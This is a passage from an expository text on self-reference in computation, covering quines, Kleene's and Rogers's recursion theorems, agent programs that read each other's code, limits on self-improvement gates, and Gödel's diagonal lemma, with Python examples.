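Moss proves that there are no others, once we simplify every program as far as the equations allow. The core of the proof is a count of the letter d:

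1. A non-empty quine in simplest form must look like d @ u, where u is also in simplest form and not empty.
2. On empty input it outputs (d @ u) @ ε = u @ (ε + u) = u @ u. Since it is a quine, u @ u must simplify to d @ u.
3. If u contains n copies of d, then u @ u contains 2n and d @ u contains n + 1.
4. Simplifying a program that doesn't contain ε never reduces the number of d's. So n + 1 is at least 2n, and n is at most 1.
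5. The only non-empty program in simplest form with fewer than two d's is d itself. So u = d, and the quine is d @ d.

Moss then adds a program w that, given any x, outputs a program that writes x. There is still only one non-empty quine, though the paper omits the long case-by-case proof for lack of space. The larger language does contain pairs of different programs that output each other, and longer cycles of every length. Austin Slattery, a student on Moss's course, found both while solving a homework problem. If we keep w but remove d, only the empty quine is left. This is consistent with the failure of the nested `print` statements, which also could only quote.

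According to the paper's abstract, the classification explains why quines in any language are "pretty much the same, except for inessential details". The theorems are narrower. Moss says that quines in real languages are not unique, and `build` will produce as many as we like if we vary a comment in the task. A standard Lisp quine follows the pattern of d @ d. But the Python quines that Moss found online substitute text into a template, as the two-line example does, and the paper doesn't try to classify quines of that kind. Like d @ d, they use one text twice, but nobody has yet turned this resemblance into a theorem.

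## Kleene's second recursion theorem

The function `build` works for any task that someone can write in Python. Kleene's second recursion theorem gives the same guarantee for every computable task, in any language where programs can edit programs. For every partial computable function f(e, x) there is a code z such that, for every x,

φ_z(x) = f(z, x)

The function f specifies what to do with a code e and an input x. It involves no self-reference, because e can be any code. On input x, the program z computes f(z, x), which is f applied to z's own code and the input. If f(e, x) = e, then z outputs its own code on every input. If f(e, x) = x + e, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions*, then z adds its own code to its input.

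Hadzilacos uses a factorial example to show how a specification behaves on codes other than z. The function f(e, x) outputs 1 if x is 0, and otherwise x times the output of program e on x − 1. For x above 0, f(e, x) is 3x if e always outputs 3, and x² if e adds 1 to its input. If e is z, f(e, x) is the factorial of x. The theorem got its name because it supplies recursion to Turing machines, which have no instruction that lets a program call itself.

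The theorem lets programmers use an extra instruction, which Hadzilacos calls GetSelf, that puts the running program's own code into a variable. For any program that uses GetSelf, there is another that computes the same function without it.

### The proof

Moschovakis gives Kleene's proof in two steps:

1. The function that takes t and x to f(S(t, t), x) is computable, because f and S are. Let e be the code of a program for it, so that φ_e(t, x) = f(S(t, t), x).
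2. Let z = S(e, e).

Moschovakis also writes out the check on a single line:

φ_z(x) = φ_{S(e, e)}(x) = φ_e(e, x) = f(S(e, e), x) = f(z, x)

The first and last equalities hold because z = S(e, e). The second is the defining property of S, since S(e, e) is the code of program e with the value e built in as its first input. The third is the equation in step 1, with t = e.

We start with f, write e, and then compute z from e, so the construction is not circular. We never run f, so it doesn't matter whether f halts. The self-reference comes from S(t, t), which builds a program's own code into that program, like the diagonal of the table of programs. Program e computes S(t, t) for whatever t it receives. When t is e, the result is S(e, e), which is the code of the running program.

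### An agent that copies its opponent

Suppose that two agent programs meet and each receives the other's code. Each outputs 1 to share something or 0 to keep it. One possible rule for an agent is to treat the other program as that program would treat it. The agent runs the other program on the agent's own code and returns the output. As a specification, this is f(e, x) = φ_x(e), and the theorem provides a z with

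φ_z(x) = φ_x(z)

Jones calls this application "mind-boggling", because the program and its input change places.

To write z out in full, we need a version of S with short output. Here is a Python counterpart of the one in Jones's tiny language. It works for programs that begin with the line `def main(t, x):`.

```python
def S(code, value):
    return code.replace("(t, x):", "(x):\n    t = " + repr(value), 1)
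```

It deletes `t` from the list of inputs and adds a line that sets `t` to the value. (The final 1 limits the change to the first place where `(t, x):` occurs.) Step 1 of the proof asks for a program that computes S(t, t) and then applies the rule:

```python
def main(t, x):
    me = t.replace("(t, x):", "(x):\n    t = " + repr(t), 1)
    env = {}
    exec(x, env)
    return env["main"](me)
```

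This text is e, and it has 133 characters. The second line computes S(t, t), and the last three run program x on the result. Step 2 builds e into itself, which gives z:

```python
def main(x):
    t = 'def main(t, x):\n    me = t.replace("(t, x):", "(x):\\n    t = " + repr(t), 1)\n    env = {}\n    exec(x, env)\n    return env["main"](me)'
    me = t.replace("(t, x):", "(x):\n    t = " + repr(t), 1)
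    env = {}
    exec(x, env)
    return env["main"](me)
```

The agent returns 1 if the other program is `def main(x): return 1` and 0 if it is `def main(x): return 0`. It also returns 1 if the other program is `def main(x): return int("exec" in x)`, which shares only with programs whose code contains "exec". We can check that `me` is the agent's code by giving the agent `def main(x): return len(x)`. It returns 279, the number of characters in the six lines above.

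The parts of the proof correspond to the parts of the agent, and to those of the earlier program that prints its own length:

```
in the proof      in the agent            in the length program
e                 the text in quotes      the template
t = e             t = '...'               s = '...'
S(t, t)           me = t.replace(...)     text = s % s
f(S(t, t), x)     the last three lines    print(len(text))
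```

To give the agent a different rule, we only have to replace the last three lines, both in e and in the quotation.

### How Kleene found it

Kleene published the theorem in 1938, in a six-page note about names for infinite ordinal numbers. According to Moschovakis, the statement and complete proof take up the last two lines of a section, and Kleene did nothing to draw attention to them. He used the theorem on the next page.

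Kleene recalled that he had proved a version of the theorem for the λ-calculus before July 1935, under the name "circular definition". When he later needed the theorem for partial computable functions, he remembered this version and found a proof "less than one line long". Some of his students once asked how anyone could discover such a proof. He answered that he had just "fiddled around" with the defining property of S, but Moschovakis suspects that this answer was facetious and that the λ-calculus had guided him.

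As far as Moschovakis knows, no one other than Kleene published an important application of the theorem until 1955. Moschovakis's survey discusses eighteen applications. Kleene used the theorem in 1951 to study von Neumann's self-reproducing machines, and Kavvos reports that Leonard Adleman later used it to construct a computer virus within a mathematical model of viruses.

Kleene always called his result "the recursion theorem", and the word "second" caught on after Rogers suggested it in 1967. Many texts now use Kleene's name for a related theorem of Rogers about changes to programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does so, and derives the version given here as a corollary. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on AI systems that improve themselves, also states Rogers's theorem under Kleene's name.

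### Two programs that each have both codes

Often we want a whole family of programs that use their own code, one for each value of some parameter y. The parameter might be a price, a password or another program's code. For this there is a stronger version of the theorem. For every partial computable f(e, y, x) there is a computable function r, defined for every y, such that

φ_{r(y)}(x) = f(r(y), y, x)

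The proof is nearly the same with the parameter y. Choose e so that φ_e(t, y, x) = f(S(t, t, y), y, x), where S now builds two values into a program, and let r(y) = S(e, e, y). Since r only edits program text, it halts for every y, even if the programs it outputs never halt.

From this version we can derive a theorem about pairs of programs. Moss, in *Recursion Theorems and Self-Replication Via Text Register Machine Programs*, credits it to Smullyan under the name "double recursion theorem". For any two partial computable specifications f(a, b, x) and g(a, b, x), there are codes a and b such that, for every x,

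φ_a(x) = f(a, b, x) and φ_b(x) = g(a, b, x)

The proof finds a for every possible b, and then finds b:

1. Treat b as a parameter. The stronger version gives a computable r, defined everywhere, with φ_{r(y)}(x) = f(r(y), y, x) for every y.
2. The function g(r(e), e, x) is a partial computable function of e and x. By the original theorem, there is a b with φ_b(x) = g(r(b), b, x).
3. Let a = r(b). The equation in step 2 becomes φ_b(x) = g(a, b, x), and the equation in step 1, with y = b, becomes φ_a(x) = f(a, b, x).

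Two finite programs, a and b, can each obtain the other's code without containing each other. Program a contains b's whole text as a built-in value. Program b contains only the recipe r, so it first computes its own code and then applies r to it to get a's code.

Moss sets an exercise that applies the theorem to write two different programs that output each other's code. Call the programs f and g, and their codes a and b. If f only had to output b and g only had to output a, a single quine would satisfy both conditions, with a = b. Instead, let f output b on input 0 and 1 on every other input, and let g output a on input 0 and 2 on every other input. The two programs then behave differently on input 1, so their codes must differ.

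The same method works for three or more programs. Its natural use is for predictors and opponents that have an agent's code, and these come up later.

### What z is sure to have

The program z computes with its own exact code, not just the code of some program with the same behaviour. This matters whenever the specification depends on the program's text.

Hadzilacos gives an example in which a program uses the length of its own code. Call a program minimal if no shorter program has the same behaviour. Suppose some program could print an endless list of different minimal programs. Then we could write a program R that gets its own code, goes through the list until it finds a program M longer than R, and from then on behaves like M. Such an M must turn up, because there are only finitely many programs of any given length. But R is shorter than M and has the same behaviour, which contradicts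 the assumption that M is minimal, so no program can print such a list.

There is also a mechanical way to find z. Kavvos states this as a theorem: some computable function h, defined for every p, satisfies

φ_{h(p)}(x) = φ_p(h(p), x)

Here p is the code of a program for the specification, and h(p) is the z we want. The function `build` does a similar job for Python.

If f is defined for every e and x, then z halts on every input, because its output on x is f(z, x). If f is only partial, z may fail to halt. For example, the agent that copies its opponent never halts when it meets an exact copy of itself, because it runs the copy on its own code, the copy runs another copy, and so on. The equation φ_z(x) = φ_x(z) doesn't determine an output here, since for x = z it reduces to φ_z(z) = φ_z(z).

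Even when z halts, it has no special access to its own output. It may be able to run its own text or reason about it, but neither is certain to produce an answer. Hadzilacos uses the theorem to prove that no program can decide, for every Turing machine and every input, whether the machine accepts the input. Suppose we count an output of 1 as accepting, and a program D took any code e and input x, always halted, and correctly reported whether program e outputs 1 on x. The theorem gives a program z that, on input x, runs D on z's own code and x, then outputs 0 if D reports a 1 and outputs 1 if it doesn't. D is therefore wrong about z, so no such D exists, and an agent can't reliably learn its own output just by consulting a general procedure of this kind.

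The construction can also be slow. Jones observes that the resulting program starts every run by building a copy of itself, even if f ignores the copy. In Moss's language, this took between 20,000 and 40,000 steps for a small specification. The factorial program is worse, because its interpreter has to interpret itself, n levels deep for input n, so the running time grows exponentially. Jones and three colleagues ran into this problem in 1989 and added to their language a symbol whose value is the text of the running program, along with a direct way to call the interpreter. The time then grew only in proportion to n, but every program had to run under an interpreter.

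### Many solutions

The equation always holds for infinitely many codes z. For example, we can add comments to the program e in step 1 of the proof, and each change gives a different z.

These solutions may behave differently. For example, an agent's rule might be to output 1 if its own code number is even and 0 if it is odd. If program texts are read as numbers in base 256, the last character determines whether the code is even or odd. A program that ends with a closing bracket, number 41 in ASCII, has an odd code. If we add a space, number 32, to the end of e and repeat the construction, the new program has an even code. Both agents follow the rule, but the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1.

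Solutions can also differ in where they are defined. *The Recursion Theorem*, an online text, gives the example of a program whose output on x must equal its own output on x + 1. A program that always outputs 7 satisfies this, and so does one that always outputs 8. The standard construction should give a program that never halts, because computing its output on x requires first computing its output on x + 1, which requires its output on x + 2, and so on forever.

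Kleene's *first* recursion theorem does single out one solution. It applies to specifications that use a program's outputs but not its text, and it gives the least solution, which has a value only where the equation requires one. In the example just given, the least solution is undefined everywhere. The second theorem also allows specifications that depend on the text, but its solution need not be the least. Moschovakis proves a single theorem that contains both.

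Computer scientists constantly use the idea behind the first theorem to give meaning to recursive programs. In *Intensionality, Definability and Computation* (2017), Abramsky calls the second theorem "strangely absent" from the field. His explanation is that reliable software is hard enough to write even when programs don't examine code.

### Which languages have the theorem

The proof uses S but never runs a program from its code, so it needs no interpreter. It does require that whenever the language can express f(e, x), it can also express f(S(t, t), x). Any language that can express S and compose programs meets this condition.

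Kleene's second recursion theorem holds even in some very weak languages. Jones carries out its construction in TINY, a language that Guillaume Bonfante and Benjamin Greenbaum devised. TINY programs can store values, take a list apart and put lists together. They have no loops or tests, so every program halts after a fixed number of steps, whatever its input. Since a TINY program is itself a nested list, building a value into it takes only a few list operations. So for every specification that TINY can express, there is a TINY program that carries it out on its own code. One such program is a quine. But a TINY program can't check whether its input is its own code, because that requires a test.

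Moss uses a language that can express every computable function but has only two symbols, `1` and `#`, and five kinds of instruction. He builds the self-referring program without an interpreter and replaces S(e, e) with the output of a certain program run on its own code. In Jones's experiments, this version ran about twice as fast as Kleene's.

Kleene's second recursion theorem can hold for a language in which every program halts, even though the diagonal argument shows that, under mild conditions, such a language can't express its own interpreter.

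Kleene's theorem also fails for some artificial numberings of programs. Kavvos cites Riccardi's result that Rogers's theorem still holds in some of these. He regards such numberings as pathological, because any nonstandard numbering of all the computable partial functions lacks either a computable S or an interpreter.

The language an agent is written in therefore determines what the agent can do with its code. If every program in the language halts, the agent always produces an action. It can still have its own complete text and, if the language allows tests, compare that text with an opponent's. But it can't follow the rule of copying whatever its opponent would do, because that requires an interpreter for every program it might meet.

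## Fixed points of changes made to an agent's program

Kleene's theorem lets a program read its own code. Other programs can rewrite that code, as when a compiler optimises it or a learning system replaces it with something better. Hartley Rogers proved that every such change that a program can carry out leaves the behaviour of at least one program unchanged.

Let h be a computable function that turns codes into codes and is defined for every code. Then there is a code e such that

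φ_e = φ_{h(e)}

Kavvos summarises this as "Every computable syntactic program transformation has a semantic fixed point." The change h operates on the program's text, and a fixed point is a program whose behaviour h leaves unchanged.

### The proof, in both directions

Rogers's theorem follows from Kleene's in three steps:

1. Let f(e, x) = φ_U(h(e), x). To compute it, apply h to e and run the resulting program on x. This is computable because h is, and because U is an interpreter.
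2. By Kleene's theorem, there is an e with φ_e(x) = f(e, x) for every x.
3. Then φ_e(x) = f(e, x) = φ_U(h(e), x) = φ_{h(e)}(x).

The program e only computes its own code, applies the change to that code, and runs the result, so it already behaves as it would after the change.

Fenner also derives Kleene's theorem from Rogers's. Given a specification f, let p be the code of a program that computes f, and let h(e) = S(p, e), the code of that program with its first input fixed as e. If e is a fixed point of h, then φ_e(x) = φ_{S(p, e)}(x) = φ_p(e, x) = f(e, x). The two theorems are therefore equivalent in any language with an interpreter and a substitution function.

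### Same behaviour, different text

Here is a change that adds a comment to the end of a program:

```python
def add_comment(code):
    return code + "\n# checked"
```

If a change h alters every program's text but not what any working program does, then h has no *textual* fixed point (a code e with h(e) = e), but every working program is a *behavioural* fixed point. Rogers's theorem guarantees only behavioural fixed points.

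Kavvos gives an example he calls "daft". The change adds 1 to even code numbers and subtracts 1 from odd ones, so it swaps 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on, leaving no number fixed. By Rogers's theorem, the two programs in at least one of these pairs must behave alike. This is unsurprising in Python, where most numbers don't decode to legal programs and so count as programs that never halt. But it is also true of numberings in which every number stands for a sensible program.

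That change depends on the program's text. Kavvos calls a change *extensional* if it turns programs with the same behaviour into programs with the same behaviour. All the changes to agents below are extensional. The agents take no input, and their possible actions are 1 and 2.

### Replacing the body with "return 1"

The simplest change throws the agent away:

```python
def make_one(code):
    return "def main(): return 1"
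```

Its behavioural fixed points are the agents that output 1, however they arrive at it. Only one of them, `def main(): return 1`, is also a textual fixed point. An agent that never halts isn't a fixed point, because its replacement halts.

Researchers who study causation call this kind of change an *intervention*. *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (Ibeling and Icard, 2019) defines it for two kinds of model. In a model with an equation for each variable, an intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant. In a simulation program, an intervention is "an operation on the code" that holds some variables fixed while the rest of the program runs.

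With programs, it matters which piece of code we replace. Two legitimate interventions on the Newcomb world program lead to opposite recommendations. Replacing the agent's own code changes both the forecast and the choice, so `return 1` earns more than `return 2`. If we replace only the call that makes the choice, the forecast stays as it was, and 2 earns $1,000 more than 1. If the agent outputs 1 and we replace that call with 2, the payoff is $1,001,000, which no agent program earns in the original world.

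Ibeling and Icard also point out that fixing a variable in a simulation at the value it would have had anyway can still affect what happens later, which is impossible in their equation models. The same can happen with agents. Suppose a world program gives a bonus if the agent's text contains the word "exec". If an agent contains the word and outputs 1, applying `make_one` leaves its action the same but removes the bonus. So a behavioural fixed point is guaranteed the same outcome after the change only if the world program doesn't read the agent's text.

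### Doing the opposite

The remaining changes run the agent first and then respond to its action:

```python
def respond(code, reply):
    return ("def main():\n"
            "    env = {}\n"
            "    exec(" + repr(code) + ", env)\n"
            "    return " + repr(reply) + "[env['main']()]\n")
```

The table `reply` gives the new agent's action for each action of the old one. With `{1: 2, 2: 1}`, the new agent does the opposite of the old. If the old agent outputs something other than 1 or 2, the lookup fails and the new agent crashes, which counts as undefined.

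No agent that halts is a fixed point of this change, because an agent that outputs 1 becomes one that outputs 2, and vice versa. An agent that never halts is a fixed point, because the new agent never gets past the line that runs the original. This is the swap from the diagonal argument, with "undefined" as its only fixed point. Fenner sets a version of it as an exercise about a machine that runs itself on the empty input and then does the opposite. The machine can neither accept nor reject, so it runs forever.

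No program can always tell from an agent's code whether the agent outputs 1. If one could, we could use it to replace every agent that outputs 1 with `return 2`, and every other agent, including those that never halt, with `return 1`. No agent would behave like its replacement, which contradicts Rogers's theorem. Yanofsky uses this argument to prove Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide a property of programs' behaviour unless every program has the property or none does.

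### Best replies in three games

Suppose two players face each other, and each has the same actions and the same payoffs. If we expect an agent to play against a copy of itself, a natural way to improve it is to find out what it does and replace it with an agent that plays the best reply. Here are your payoffs in three such games:

```
prisoner's dilemma    other plays 1   other plays 2
you play 1                  2               0
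you play 2                  3               1

coordination          other plays 1   other plays 2
you play 1                  2               0
you play 2                  0               1

anti-coordination     other plays 1   other plays 2
you play 1                  0               1
you play 2                  1               0
```

In the prisoner's dilemma, 1 means cooperating and 2 means defecting. Defecting always raises your payoff by one, though both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the coordination game, two people want to meet in one of two cafés, and both like café 1 better. In the anti-coordination game, they want to avoid each other.

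The best reply is the action with the highest payoff in each column. Passing these replies to `respond` gives the following fixed points:

```
game                  reply           fixed points that halt
prisoner's dilemma    {1: 2, 2: 2}    agents that output 2
coordination          {1: 1, 2: 2}    agents that output 1 or 2
anti-coordination     {1: 2, 2: 1}    none
```

One action is its own best reply in the prisoner's dilemma, two are in the coordination game, and none are in the anti-coordination game. In all three games, agents that never halt are also fixed points, because `respond` runs the agent before it looks anything up. That run is unnecessary in the prisoner's dilemma, since the reply is 2 whichever action the agent takes. A change that skipped the run and returned `def main(): return 2` would have only halting fixed points.

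Two actions allow only four reply tables: always 1, always 2, the same action, or the other action. So in a game without ties, a best-reply change lacks a halting fixed point only when the best reply is always the other action.

If an action is its own best reply, then both players choosing it is a symmetric Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing alone. Cheng, Reeves and colleagues (2004), in *Notes on Equilibria in Symmetric Games*, show that every symmetric game with two actions has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. This is consistent with the table, because the two players may do different things. In the anti-coordination game, one plays 1 and the other plays 2. This requires a pair of programs, since a single agent program can't do both. Fenner states a version of Rogers's theorem for pairs: for any two computable changes f and g, there are programs R and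 S such that R behaves like f(R, S) and S behaves like g(R, S). If f gives the best reply to S and g gives the best reply to R, then R can output 1 while S outputs 2.

Another solution is to let the agents randomise. Cheng and colleagues note that every finite symmetric game then has a symmetric equilibrium, as a special case of Nash's theorem. In the anti-coordination game, each player picks 1 with probability 1/2. Game theorists can use Kakutani's theorem, which *Fixed Point Discussion* groups with Brouwer's, to prove that such equilibria exist. The swap has no fixed point among the two actions, so Nash's theorem relies on probabilities and Rogers's on programs that never answer.

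### What the construction delivers in the coordination game

The coordination game looks like the easy case. There are two useful fixed points, and one pays twice as much as the other. But the construction in the proof of Rogers's theorem finds neither of them. To carry it out, we give `build` the following task, with the definition of `respond` pasted in above it:

```python
def main():
    env = {}
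    exec(respond(text, {1: 1, 2: 2}), env)
    return env["main"]()
```

Let z be the resulting program, so that `text` holds the code of z. This is what happens when we run it:

1. z computes its own code and passes it to `respond`, which returns a new program, h(z), with the text of z in quotation marks.
2. z runs h(z).
3. h(z) runs the quoted copy of z, to get an action to match.
4. The copy computes its own code, makes another h(z) and runs it, which leads back to step 3.

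No level ever receives an action, so z never halts. The best reply in this game is to repeat the other player's action, so z in effect runs itself and returns the result. The equation for its action therefore requires only that the action equal itself, which is satisfied by 1, by 2, and by z returning no action.

Kavvos presents a theorem, due to Piergiorgio Odifreddi, that explains this result. It concerns rules that use a program only by running it. For a suitable implementation of such a rule, the standard construction gives the least solution, which here has no output. The same construction fails to halt in the prisoner's dilemma if we use `respond`, even though 2 is the best reply to everything.

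A change that also depends on the agent's text can do better. Kavvos describes a trick of Rogers's, which we can adapt to the coordination game. Because the construction is mechanical and a program can have its own code, a change h can compute the fixed point that the construction will produce for h. We define h to return `def main(): return 1` when it receives that fixed point's code, and to do what `respond` does with every other code. The fixed point must then behave like `return 1`, so it goes to the better café. Since the best reply to 1 is 1, h still gives a best reply to every agent that acts. `respond` and h have the same effect on the behaviour of every agent, but the construction produces an agent that never acts from `respond` and an agent that earns 2 from h. If we use `return 2` in the trick instead, the agent earns 1.

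A program can play this game without referring to itself. With two actions and a known reply table, it can try each action in a loop and return one that is its own best reply, which here is 1. This works because the change affects the agent only through its action, and there are only two actions to try.

### Can a program improve every agent?

An *improver* is a program that takes the code of any agent, always halts, and returns the code of a supposedly better agent. By Rogers's theorem, no improver changes the behaviour of every agent. In fact, every improver leaves the behaviour of infinitely many agents unchanged, because Kleene's equation has infinitely many solutions.

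This may not limit self-improvement, because the fixed points can be agents that don't need improving. In the Newcomb world, `make_one` turns every agent that earns $1,000 into one that earns $1,000,000, and it also replaces the agents that never halt. The only agents whose behaviour it doesn't change are those that output 1, which already earn $1,000,000.

Suppose the world pays an agent one dollar for each unit of the whole number it outputs, and nothing if it never halts. Every agent could do better in this world, so an improver fails on any agent whose behaviour it leaves unchanged. The improver "run the agent and add 1 to its output" raises the payoff of every agent that halts with a number. It fails only on the others, which earn nothing. An improver that also raised the payoff of those agents would have to change every agent's behaviour, which the theorem shows is impossible.

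Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove a stronger limit on telling whether a change is an improvement. They consider a *gate*, a program that always halts and decides whether to replace an agent p with a proposed agent q. An agent scores 1 if it outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. No gate accepts exactly the true improvements. To see this, let p be an agent that outputs 0. The recursion theorem gives a q that runs the gate on p and q itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. The gate therefore either accepts a q that is no better than p or rejects a q that is better.

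Moser and colleagues admit that this result is close to Rice's theorem. They also show that no program that always halts can do the weaker task of taking the code of any proposal generator and returning a true improvement whenever the generator offers one. A gate can avoid accepting bad changes by rejecting everything, or avoid rejecting good ones by accepting everything. A more useful compromise is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after finding a proof that the rewrite helps. If its proof system is sound, it never accepts a bad change, but any gate of this type fails to accept infinitely many good ones.

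These results are about judging arbitrary proposals. `make_one` gives every agent the top score under the measure that Moser and colleagues use, without judging anything. They say that their theorems don't imply that self-improvement cannot occur. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use the recursion theorem to construct programs that simulate and modify their own code. They also prove that improvement is undecidable in general.

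Moser and colleagues restore the guarantees by limiting the running time and the number of proposals. If an agent scores only when it outputs 1 within T steps, a program can run all of the finitely many proposals and pick an improvement. The trick with q then fails because q would have to run this search within T steps, and the search takes longer.

But the limits cause a different problem, which doesn't involve self-reference. Suppose an agent can solve all 100 tasks in a test, but takes longer than the time limit on each. Its true score is 100 and its measured score is 0. An update then makes it fast enough on one task but unable to solve another, so the measured score rises to 1 and the true score falls to 99. After 50 such updates, both scores are 50. Each update raised the measured score, so accepting it was correct by the gate's criterion, but the agent now solves half as many tasks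 as it did at the start. Occasionally running the tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

### If every program must halt

In several of these examples, the unwanted fixed point was an agent that never acts. A language in which every program halts would rule out such agents, but Rogers's theorem would no longer hold.

A change that makes an agent do the opposite has no fixed point in a language where every agent halts and outputs 1 or 2. We can make this change without an interpreter by pasting the agent's text into a longer program as a subroutine and swapping its answer. The new agent also halts, and its action always differs from the old one's. The proof of Rogers's theorem fails at step 1 because f runs h(e) for every possible e, which requires an interpreter, and a language of this kind usually can't express its own interpreter.

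Kleene's theorem can still hold in such a language, as it does in the list-handling language TINY. But Rogers's theorem fails in TINY, because adding an instruction that puts a program's output inside a longer list changes the output of every program. This is consistent with Jones's remark that Kleene's version seems in some sense more general than Rogers's.

The useful fixed points still exist in a language where every program halts. `return 1` and `return 2` are best replies to themselves in the coordination game, as is `return 2` in the prisoner's dilemma. But in such a language we have to check each change separately to find out whether it has a fixed point.

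## Gödel's diagonal lemma: statements that refer to themselves

A program that does the opposite of itself never halts, because "undefined" is the only fixed point of the swap. A sentence of arithmetic is either true or false, so it can't be undefined in this way. Even so, a close analogue of Kleene's theorem holds for sentences, and we can use it to write an agent whose action depends on what a theory proves about that action.

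### How arithmetic describes a run of a program

The language of arithmetic has few symbols: 0, a mark for "the next number" (so 0′ is 1 and 0″ is 2), +, ×, =, variables, and logical symbols such as ∃ for "there is". A *formula* like ∃y (x = y + y) has a free variable x and is true of some numbers but not others. A *sentence* has no free variables.

*Gödel numbering* gives each formula a code number. Gödel used products of prime powers. *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (Oberhoff, 2024) recommends reading the formula's text as a number instead, as we did with programs, so that `0=0` becomes 3,161,392. The standard notation ⌜G⌝ stands for the numeral of G's code number, so F(⌜G⌝) means that this number has the property F.

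To express "program e outputs 1", we state that there is a record of a run of e that ends with the output 1. A record is a list of numbers, but the language has variables only for single numbers. Gödel solved this with the β function, which packs a list of any length into two numbers x and y (O'Connor, 2019, *How can basic arithmetic make a self-referential sentence?*). Entry i of the list, counting from 0, is the remainder when we divide x by 1 + (i + 1)y.

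For example, the Collatz program goes through the values 4, 2, 1 when its input is 4. The numbers x = 209 and y = 4 encode this list, because 209 leaves the remainders 4, 2 and 1 when divided by 5, 9 and 13. So the claim that the program halts on input 4 becomes a claim about numbers:

> There are x, y and n such that entry 0 is 4, entry n is 1, and for every i below n, entry i + 1 is half of entry i if entry i is even, and three times entry i plus 1 if it is odd.

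The numbers 209, 4 and 2 make it true. We can define remainders using only addition and multiplication, since a is the remainder of x divided by m if a is less than m and x = q × m + a for some q. Other programs have more complicated states, but we can pack several numbers into one. O'Connor does this with Cantor's pairing function, which turns the pair (2, 3) into 18. Applying the method to the universal program gives a single formula Out(e, y), which is true if program e, run without input, outputs y.

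If program e never halts, Out(e, 1) is false. Oberhoff warns against confusing "program e outputs something other than 1", which is true only if e halts, with "program e does not output 1", which is also true if e never halts.

### Which theories suffice

A *theory* consists of some axioms and everything that follows from them. Robinson arithmetic, or Q, has only seven axioms. By the first three, 0 is not the next number after anything, different numbers have different next numbers, and every number except 0 comes next after some number. The other four give the rules for adding and multiplying:

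```
x + 0 = x        x + y′ = (x + y)′
x × 0 = 0        x × y′ = x + (x × y)
```

Q is very weak. It proves that 2 + 3 = 3 + 2, but not that x + y = y + x for all x and y. It is still strong enough for the diagonal lemma, because checking the record of a particular run is a finite calculation with particular numbers. Oberhoff proves that Q *represents* every computable function f, which means that there is a formula for f with which Q proves, whenever f(x) = y, that the output of f on x is y and nothing else. The same is true of any theory that includes Q's axioms, such as Peano arithmetic, which adds the principle of induction.

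### The lemma and its proof

The *diagonal lemma* holds for any theory that includes Q. For every formula F(x) there is a sentence G such that the theory proves

G ↔ F(⌜G⌝)

where ↔ means "if and only if". Arithmetic has no word like "this", as MIT OpenCourseWare notes on self-reference point out, so G has to describe itself by other means. Python can show how. To *diagonalise* a text is to replace the letter x in it with a quotation of the whole text:

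```python
def diag(a): return a.replace("x", repr(a))
```

The expression `diag('diag(x)')` evaluates to its own text. We can also wrap a test around it:

```python
len(diag('len(diag(x)) < 100')) < 100
```

The part from `diag` to the closing bracket after the quotation evaluates to the text of the whole line. The line is therefore true if and only if its own text has fewer than 100 characters, and it has 37.

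In arithmetic, numerals take the place of quotations. Let d be the function that takes the code number of a formula A(x) and returns the code number of A(⌜A(x)⌝), the same formula with its own number in place of x. This is a mechanical edit of a text, so some formula D(x, y) represents it. The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* then goes as follows, with slightly different letters:

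1. Given F, let B(x) be the formula ∃y (D(x, y) ∧ F(y)). It is true of x if F is true of d(x). Let k be the code number of B(x).
2. Let G be B(k), which is the sentence ∃y (D(k, y) ∧ F(y)).
3. Since k is the number of B(x), d(k) is the number of B(k), which is G. The theory can carry out this calculation, so it proves that D(k, y) holds if and only if y = ⌜G⌝.
4. The theory therefore proves that G is equivalent to ∃y (y = ⌜G⌝ ∧ F(y)), which is equivalent to F(⌜G⌝).

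Only step 3 uses the theory's axioms of arithmetic. The proof makes no assumption about F, and it doesn't establish whether G is true. G contains the number k of the shorter formula B(x), not its own number, just as a quine quotes only part of its text.

### The lemma beside Kleene's theorem

The two proofs match line by line:

```
Kleene's theorem               diagonal lemma
f(e, x)                        F(x)
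S(t, t)                        d(t)
φ_e(t, x) = f(S(t, t), x)      B(x) is ∃y (D(x, y) ∧ F(y))
z = S(e, e)                    G is B(k), so ⌜G⌝ = d(k)
φ_z(x) = f(z, x)               the theory proves G ↔ F(⌜G⌝)
```

We can also get the lemma directly from a program that has its own code. If we give `build` the task

```python
print("The output of this program is short: " + text)
```

it returns a program that prints a sentence about its own output, and that output is the sentence itself. For arithmetic, Kleene's theorem gives a program z that outputs the code number of the sentence ∃y (Out(z, y) ∧ F(y)). Call this sentence G. Since z halts, the theory proves that z outputs ⌜G⌝ and nothing else, and so it proves that G is equivalent to F(⌜G⌝). Oberhoff's own proof is similar, and runs a program on its own code.

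In both theorems the specification receives a text, so F can depend on how G is written. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) therefore classifies G as an *intensional* fixed point. But in Kleene's equation, one program's outputs are those specified for its own code, while the lemma relates two sentences with different texts, G and F(⌜G⌝). The theory proves that these sentences are both true or both false, but it may be unable to prove which.

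Suppose some formula of arithmetic, True(x), were true of exactly the code numbers of true sentences of arithmetic. Applying the lemma to "not True(x)" would give a sentence that is true if and only if it is not true. A program in this position runs forever, but a sentence must be true or false, so there is no such formula. This is Alfred Tarski's theorem that truth in arithmetic can't be defined within arithmetic.

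Provability is different, because a theory may prove neither a sentence nor its negation. Let □P be the arithmetical statement that the theory proves P. Gödel's sentence G satisfies G ↔ ¬□G, where ¬ means "not". If the theory proved G, it would also prove □G, and hence ¬G, so it would be inconsistent. If it proved ¬G, it would prove □G although no proof of G exists, which is impossible if all its theorems are true. So a theory whose theorems are all true leaves G undecided, and G is true because it has no proof. Leaving G undecided avoids a contradiction, much as a program that refers to itself can avoid one when its output is undefined.

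### From Gödel to Carnap

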